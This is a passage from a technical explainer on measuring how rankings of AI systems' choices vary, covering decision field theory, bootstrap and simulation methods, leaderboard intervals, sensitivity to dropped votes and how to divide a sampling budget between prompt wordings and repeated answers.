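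$\Gamma$ contains the two average leads and $\Lambda$ their covariance matrix. The choice probability is the part of a two-dimensional normal distribution where both leads are above zero:

$$P(A) = \int_0^\infty\!\!\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{2\pi\sqrt{|\Lambda|}}\; e^{-\frac{1}{2}(X-\Gamma)^{\mathsf T}\Lambda^{-1}(X-\Gamma)}\, dX$$

With $n$ options, the integral has $n-1$ dimensions. Das and Geisler (2021) note in *A method to integrate and classify normal distributions* that the integral over a region with a single flat boundary reduces to one value of $\Phi$. This makes the two-option case easy to calculate. More complicated regions have no general formula, apart from special cases, so software has to integrate numerically.

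Busemeyer and Diederich's three laptops, of which A and B are similar, illustrate the method. With perfect memory and no competition, A's average lead over B grows by 0.03 per unit of time, and its average lead over C grows by 1.20. The variances of these leads grow by 22.5 and 57.1 per unit of time, and their covariance by 12.1. The table gives the probabilities at four deadlines. The middle two deadlines match the average decision times of the two threshold rules discussed earlier.

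| Deadline | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32% | 31% | 37% |
| 1.05 | 34% | 33% | 33% |
| 6.43 | 38% | 37% | 25% |
| 25 | 44% | 42% | 14% |

C leads early, as it did with the low threshold, because its two leads rise and fall together. At a very short deadline the average leads are negligible, and the integral simplifies to

$$P = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{2\pi}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between an option's two leads. It is 0.80 for C and 0.34 for A, which gives 40% and 30%.

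The stopping rule also affects choices when the average decision time is the same. C won 40% of choices with a threshold that took 1.05 units on average, compared with 33% at a fixed deadline of 1.05 units. The fixed-time formula is therefore wrong for a system that stops at a threshold.

Adding up the covariance matrix step by step is slow when a researcher has to repeat it thousands of times to fit a model. Earlier work avoided the sum by assuming unlimited deliberation. Hancock, Hess and Choudhury (2018), in *Decision field theory: Improvements to current methodology and comparisons with standard choice modelling techniques*, derived a formula for any number of steps. They stack the columns of each covariance matrix into one long column, written $\text{vec}$, and build a larger matrix $Z$ from products of pairs of entries in $S$, so that $\text{vec}(SQS^{\mathsf T}) = Z\,\text{vec}(Q)$.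 The sum is then another geometric series:

$$\text{vec}\,\Omega(t) = (I-Z)^{-1}(I-Z^t)\,\text{vec}(Q)$$

With perfect memory and no competition, $I - Z$ has no inverse, but $\Omega(t) = tQ$ if the process starts from a known state.

The formula was tested on people's travel choices. For Swiss rail users choosing between two routes, estimating the number of deliberation steps instead of assuming unlimited time made almost no difference. For British commuters choosing among three trips, the estimate was about four steps, and the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, rose from −3,676 to −3,599. That is a large gain for one extra parameter, so assuming unlimited time can make the fit much worse. The gain is weaker evidence that people deliberated in four steps, because different combinations of memory and time can produce similar choices.

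### Where the formulas fail

The standard error, the sample sizes and the majority-vote formula all require independent samples. Bay and Yearick borrow a correction from survey research. If any two of $n$ answers have a correlation of $\rho$, they carry as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 answers are worth about nine, and no number of answers is worth more than ten.

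Bay and Yearick report that the dependence between repeated answers to the same problem is close to zero, so fresh calls with a fixed prompt can usually be treated as independent. This assumption fails when a researcher pools answers to different prompts. A hundred answers to each of five wordings give a precise estimate for those five wordings, but they provide only five samples of how the model responds to wording in general.

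*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) compares Wilson intervals for language models' choices in games, which treat trials as independent, with intervals that group all trials from the same experimental condition. The grouped intervals were a median of 4.1 times wider for individual models. Because width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the repeated trials gave about as much information as one seventeenth as many independent trials.

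Dependence also limits what a vote among different models can achieve. In a theorem from *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), every model's error depends partly on a shared factor, such as a misleading question. If each model is wrong with probability $e$ and the correlation between the underlying factors is $\rho$, the error rate of a very large vote tends to

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(e)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

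With $e = 0.4$ and $\rho = 0.25$, it falls only to 31%, whereas independent voters would bring it to zero.

With threshold rules, the difficulty is instead the number of possible preference states. There is a simple formula for two options and perfect memory. For more general cases, Busemeyer and Diederich divide the possible states into a grid and calculate the probability of moving between its points. With ten grid steps from the starting point to each threshold, two options need 21 points and three need 496. Each further option adds a dimension, so the grid soon becomes too large to use, and simulation is more practical.

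An exact calculation can still give the wrong answer if it assumes the wrong noise model. In the earlier example where C was much noisier than A and B, C won 47% of choices among all three, and A and B won 27% each. A researcher who put those shares into the Plackett–Luce formula would predict that C beats A 64% of the time in a choice between the two. C actually beats A only 47% of the time, so the formula ranks the pair in the wrong order. More samples of the three-way choice would make the prediction more precise but wouldn't correct it, while a few hundred direct comparisons of A and C would reveal the error.

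## Estimating ranking variability by simulation and resampling

Formulas soon become impractical when a system ranks many options or stops at a threshold. A researcher can instead use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer produces many rankings and counts the results.

Researchers can estimate how much rankings vary by simulating a fitted model, such as Bradley–Terry or decision field theory, with random numbers. This shows how much rankings would vary if the model's equations and parameters were right. Researchers can also sample the AI system itself, which takes more computation but gives new information about the system. The bootstrap reuses existing answers. It draws a new set of the same size with replacement, so some answers can appear more than once and others not at all, and then recalculates the ranking. Repeating this many times shows how different the ranking might have been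 if the researcher had run the same study again.

Suppose a language model chose laptop A in 14 of 20 answers. A million simulated choices with a probability of 0.70 would estimate A's share with a standard error of 0.0005, but this measures only the simulation's error. Resampling the 20 answers gives a standard error of about 0.10 for the model's choice probability, and only more calls to the model can reduce it. The bootstrap also can't produce choices that are missing from the data, so when all 20 answers are A, it wrongly shows no uncertainty, as the simple interval does.

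### Simulating deliberation

The two-option example, in which the preference difference $x$ starts at −1, takes a few lines of code:

1. Set $x$ to −1.
2. Draw $z$ from a standard normal distribution and replace $x$ with $0.9x + 0.1 + 0.5z$.
3. Repeat step 2 until the deadline, here ten steps.
4. Record A if $x$ is above zero and B otherwise.
5. Do steps 1 to 4 again for each new run, then divide the number of A results by the number of runs.

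If the first three draws are 0.4, −1.1 and 1.6, $x$ moves from −1 to −0.60, then to −0.99, then to 0.01. A would narrowly win if the deadline were three steps.

The exact probability of A at ten steps is 0.61. With 10,000 runs, the simulation's standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.61 \times 0.39}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.005$$

so about 95% of such simulations give an answer between 0.60 and 0.62. Getting one more decimal place takes 100 times as many runs. The simulation also works without normal noise, for example by adding 0.5 with probability 0.6 and subtracting 0.5 otherwise, in place of $0.1 + 0.5z$.

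To simulate a choice among three or more options, the program stores one preference per option, updates them all with the decision field theory equation, and stops when one reaches a threshold. With ten options, it tracks only ten numbers. Busemeyer and Diederich's grid grows from 496 points for three options to about 316,000 for five and 4 trillion for ten.

The size of each step can change the winner. Suppose a program runs Busemeyer and Diederich's three-laptop example with each comparison as one whole step and no other noise. At a threshold of 2.5, C wins immediately if the first comparison is on price, because that raises its preference by 3.95. Overall, C wins 53% of runs, A wins 47% and B never wins. Busemeyer and Diederich used small steps and extra noise, and C's share was only 29%. To approximate small steps with perfect memory, a program can multiply the average change by a fraction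 $h$ and the standard deviation by $\sqrt{h}$, then reduce $h$ until the results settle. Whole steps might be more realistic for a language model that makes one comparison per sentence, so the step size is an assumption to report.

With memory loss, preferences can stay below the threshold for a long time, so the program needs a limit on the number of steps. It is better to report runs still undecided at that limit as a separate outcome, because discarding them would favour options that tend to win quickly.

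A threshold also determines only the winner. The program could rank the other options by their preferences when the winner reaches the threshold, or remove the winner and deliberate again. In the whole-step example, when C wins on the first comparison, B ranks second because its current preference is −1.90 and A's is −2.05. But a new deliberation between A and B would usually favour A, which is better on the attribute that gets more attention.

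### Tables of rank probabilities

A rank-probability table gives the share of runs in which each option comes first, second and so on. For the options with logits of 2.0, 1.5 and 0, a program can add a Gumbel error to each logit, sort the totals and count the positions. With enough runs, the results approach these values:

| Option | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57.4% | 35.5% | 7.1% |
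| B | 34.8% | 49.9% | 15.3% |
| C | 7.8% | 14.6% | 77.6% |

Each row and each column adds up to 100%. The table shows that C's last place is much more secure than A's first place.

Such tables come from stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA), a method for helping groups choose when they haven't stated how much each criterion matters. In *SMAA*, Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998) asked which weights would make each option the best. *SMAA-2* extended the analysis from first place to every rank. For a given set of weights, an option's rank is one plus the number of options that score higher. *As simple as possible but not simpler in Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding* (2019) describes how to estimate the probability of each rank by Monte Carlo simulation when the weights and the options' values are uncertain.

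Suppose the weight on quality in the three-laptop example is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Above 0.5 the order is A, B, C, and below 0.5 it is C, B, A. A and C each come first half the time, and B is always second. This 50% is a share of possible weights, so it doesn't mean that a system with fixed weights would change its ranking in half of its runs.

The percentages in a rank table can therefore reflect either uncertainty about the scores or variation in single choices. *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), which ranks language models on creative ideas, reports uncertainty about the scores. It draws new Bradley–Terry scores from a normal distribution with the fitted means and covariances, then counts how often each model takes each rank. Adding Gumbel errors to the scores would instead show how single choices vary. The two sets of percentages can differ greatly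 because, with enough answers, an option that is only modestly favoured in single choices will rank first in practically every bootstrap resample.

A rank table also leaves out which positions occur together in a run. A system that picks at random from A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B has the same table as one that shuffles the options, with 33% in every cell. But the first system ranks A above B in two thirds of runs, and the second in half. Keeping the full rankings, or at least the pairwise shares, preserves this difference.

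### Resampling a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website that shows visitors two language models' answers to their prompt and asks which is better. Its leaderboard uses a Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into scores. To bootstrap the rankings, a researcher draws as many votes as the data contain, with replacement, refits the scores and records each language model's rank. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of a language model's ranks is its interval. LMArena, which publishes the leaderboard, now calculates the score intervals with a formula instead of the bootstrap. This was one of several changes that together made its software more than 30 times faster.

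The leaderboard converts these intervals into a "rank spread". As Arena explains, a model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the lower end of its own.

| Model | Score interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1490 to 1510 | 1 to 2 |
| Y | 1483 to 1507 | 1 to 3 |
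| Z | 1472 to 1488 | 2 to 3 |

Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. X and Z are therefore tied because both could be second, even though X's whole score interval is above Z's. Counting the resamples in which one model ranks above the other is a better way to compare the two.

*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) distinguishes intervals that are each right 95% of the time from a set in which every interval is right at once 95% of the time. The first guarantee is weaker. If the errors were independent, 20 separate intervals would all be right only 36% of the time. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) calculated intervals with the stronger guarantee from a public set of Arena votes. These intervals matched Arena's spreads for about half of the models and were wider for the rest.

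The ordinary bootstrap tends to overstate the stability of close rankings because it treats the observed gap as the true one. If two models are equally good, each would come first in half of new studies, but the bootstrap would, on average, give the observed leader a 75% chance of staying first. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, reduce this problem by drawing fewer tasks than the data contain, which makes chance gaps smaller relative to the noise in each resample.

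Xu and colleagues applied the method to 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks. The two tied leaders came first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of resamples, and the entry in third place did so in 26.4%. Selecting the highest score also favours lucky entries. They estimate that luck added 0.9 percentage points to the leaders' 79.2%. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

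The correction is only partial at this sample size. Each resample had 268 tasks, so when two models are equally good, the average chance that the one leading by luck stays first falls only from 75% to about 70%. Smaller resamples also make a real lead look less secure than it would be on 500 tasks. An entry two standard errors ahead of its only rival would stay first in 98% of ordinary resamples but 93% of the smaller ones. The figures of about 30% are good evidence of a close contest, but not precise forecasts.

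No resampling method accounts for errors that all the data share. *AmbiHTMLBench* (2026), which compares systems for reading web pages, resampled 1,113 blocks of pages 2,000 times and refitted the scores each time. The paper warns that ranking first in every resample does not make a system's top rank certain, because the resampling keeps the automated judge's predictions fixed.

### How few votes can change first place

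Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the votes that did most to keep the leader ahead, and refitted the scores to check the result. In a historical Chatbot Arena dataset, removing two of 57,477 votes swapped the first- and second-place models, both versions of GPT-4.

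The second-placed model lost both votes, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets have the most influence because a vote moves a Bradley–Terry score in proportion to the gap between the result and the prediction. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss lowers its score 19 times as much as a win raises it.

Removing votes at random had much less effect. When the researchers dropped a random 1% of the votes, about 575, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. The two versions were almost tied, so the search could change the leader by finding votes whose removal shifted the result in the same direction, whereas the effects of random removals mostly cancel out. The data therefore don't separate first from second, but this doesn't mean the whole leaderboard is arbitrary.

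Grouping models with overlapping bootstrap intervals made the ranking more stable, but removing 29 votes, or 0.05%, still changed which models shared first place. With any cutoff, a small change can move a borderline model across the line. MT-bench, a smaller test with expert judges and carefully written questions, was more stable. Changing its leader required removing 92 of its 3,355 votes, or 2.7%.

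### Dividing a sampling budget

A study of an AI system's choices has to decide how many prompt wordings to use and how many answers to collect for each. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance of the choice probability between wordings and $\sigma_w^2$ the average variance of single answers within a wording. With $k$ wordings and $r$ answers to each, the variance of the estimated average is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{kr}$$

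Suppose a model picks laptop A 60% of the time on average, with a variance of 0.04 between wordings and 0.2 within them. The table shows four ways to use 200 calls.

| Wordings | Answers to each | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 0.011 | 0.105 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.005 | 0.071 |
| 40 | 5 | 0.002 | 0.045 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.0012 | 0.035 |

With four wordings, nearly all the variance comes from the choice of wordings, so taking more answers to each would hardly help. One answer to each of 200 wordings gives the most precise average, but separating the variation due to wording from the variation due to random sampling requires at least two answers per wording. If a product always uses one fixed prompt, the variance between wordings doesn't matter, and all the calls should use that prompt.

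New wordings also take time to write and check. If each one costs $c_p$ and each call costs $c_g$, the best number of answers per wording is

$$r^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2\,c_p}{\sigma_b^2\,c_g}}$$

In the example, the best number of answers per wording is five if a new wording costs as much as five calls, and ten if it costs as much as 20. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) derived the same rule for coding tests, with problems in place of wordings, in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 problems, with two prompts. For the median model, unlimited repetition would have cut the variance by a factor of only 1.34 compared with a single run, because about 80% of problems had the same result in all five runs. In the laptop example, the factor is 6. Repeated answers are more useful for close choices than for problems a model nearly always passes or fails,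 so a pilot should measure both variances before the main study.

The bootstrap has to draw whole wordings, keeping all the answers to each one together. Drawing single answers treats 200 answers to four wordings as 200 independent pieces of evidence. In the example, that gives a variance of about 0.0012 instead of 0.011, which makes the intervals about three times too narrow. Zhou, Wen and colleagues found that pooling all runs made their intervals about half as wide as they should be for new problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on their leaderboard were too close to separate.

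Resampling whole wordings, each with all its answers, is still unreliable when a study has very few wordings. Four wordings allow only 35 different resamples, and the variance estimate is about a quarter too low on average. Forty wordings largely solve both problems. When a ranking covers many pairs of options, each resample of wordings should apply to every pair, because one wording can affect them all.

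Researchers who only need to find a good option face a similar choice between breadth and depth. In *Optimal allocation of finite sampling capacity in accumulator models*, Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote (2021) used formulas and Monte Carlo simulation to study an agent that must divide a fixed amount of time among many options in advance. When time was very short, the agent did best by examining five options equally and ignoring the rest. This result assumes that the options look alike at the start, and the method can't produce a full ranking. A researcher who can pause partway should instead move calls from clear losers to close contenders.

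### The cost of continuations

Sampling continuations throughout a chain of thought is much more expensive than repeating a question. If a chain has $L$ tokens, with a checkpoint every $c$ tokens and $S$ continuations from each, and the continuations run to about the same total length, the number of new tokens is roughly

$$\frac{S L^2}{2c}$$

Sampling 30 continuations at every token of a 2,000-token chain requires generating 60 million tokens. Sampling only at every 100th token reduces this to 600,000. Both totals grow with the square of the chain's length. The forking analysis by Bigelow and colleagues cost about $2 per answer with GPT-3.5, so they limited it to 30 questions per task.

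Even 30 continuations give only a rough estimate. If they split evenly, the standard error is 0.09, and the standard error of the difference between two checkpoints is 0.13.

Forced answers take less computation than continuations because they need only a few tokens. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* reports that its forced-answer checks use about 1% of the computation in a training step for mathematics and under 5% for code. Forced answers don't measure the same thing as continuations, but they can show where to sample them. A researcher could force answers at every checkpoint and then sample 100 continuations at each of five points where the answer shifts. For the 2,000-token chain, that would take about 500,000 tokens and reduce the standard error at each point to 0.05. Some continuations should also start from randomly chosen points, in case the forced answers miss a change. Spreading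 the computation over several chains helps too, since one chain is weak evidence about the others.

### When the ranking agrees but the winner changes

*On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Du, Liang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 20 prompts by how accurately three small models answered questions with them. It used questions from MMLU and GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, and repeated each test with five random seeds. The table shows some results with 200 questions per seed.

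| Model and task | Mean Spearman correlation | Pairs of seeds with the same best prompt | Different winners in five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini, GSM8K | 0.91 | 20% | 3 |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 0.88 | 20% | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 0.86 | 10% | 4 |
| Phi-3 mini, MMLU | 0.82 | 30% | 3 |

Seeds disagreed about which prompt was best in four out of five comparisons, even though the correlation between their rankings was high, at 0.91. Du and colleagues explain that weak prompts reliably ranked low, while the strong ones were too close to separate. The four-in-five figure is rough because five seeds give only ten pairs.

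Each seed selected a different subset of questions. The models always took the most likely token, so the instability came from the choice of questions, and repeating the same questions would not have revealed it.

Du and colleagues suggest choosing the prompt with the highest lower bound (mean accuracy minus one standard error), and report that on GSM8K this consistently matches or beats choosing by the mean. Their own results don't support that, since the lower bound did worse on held-out seeds in two of the nine GSM8K comparisons. Across both tasks, it did better in six comparisons, worse in four and the same in eight. If several prompts are nearly tied, naming them all may be more useful than looking for a better way to pick one.

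### A procedure for measuring ranking variability

1. Decide whose experience the study should describe. Fix the model version, temperature, reasoning setting and token limit to match it, and decide whether the result should apply to one prompt or to wordings in general.
2. Write at least ten wordings with the same meaning for a pilot. Present the options in both orders, draw new labels for every call, and collect three to five answers per wording and order. Estimate the variance within and between wordings separately for each order, so that position bias doesn't look like random noise.
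3. Use the variances and costs to divide the remaining budget. For conclusions about wordings in general, aim for about 40 wordings.
4. Collect the answers in random order so that changes on the server don't all affect one wording. Keep refusals and unreadable answers as separate outcomes.
5. Calculate each option's choice probability, the pairwise shares and the average ranking. Show the results for each option order before averaging them.
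6. Resample whole wordings at least 2,000 times, recalculating the full ranking each time. Use the results for intervals and for a rank table that shows uncertainty about the average ranking.
7. If the system returns full rankings, make a second rank table from the single runs to show what users would see. If it returns only one choice, report the choice probabilities instead.
8. Remove each wording in turn and check whether first place changes. For a fitted model, also remove the few most influential answers and refit.
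9. If the study uses a fitted model, simulate new answers from it and compare them with answers left out of the fitting. Report the number of runs, the step size and any runs that did not reach a decision.
10. Publish the prompts, settings, dates and raw answers with the rankings. Report how often two runs agree on first place alongside any rank correlation, and list options together when the data can't separate them.
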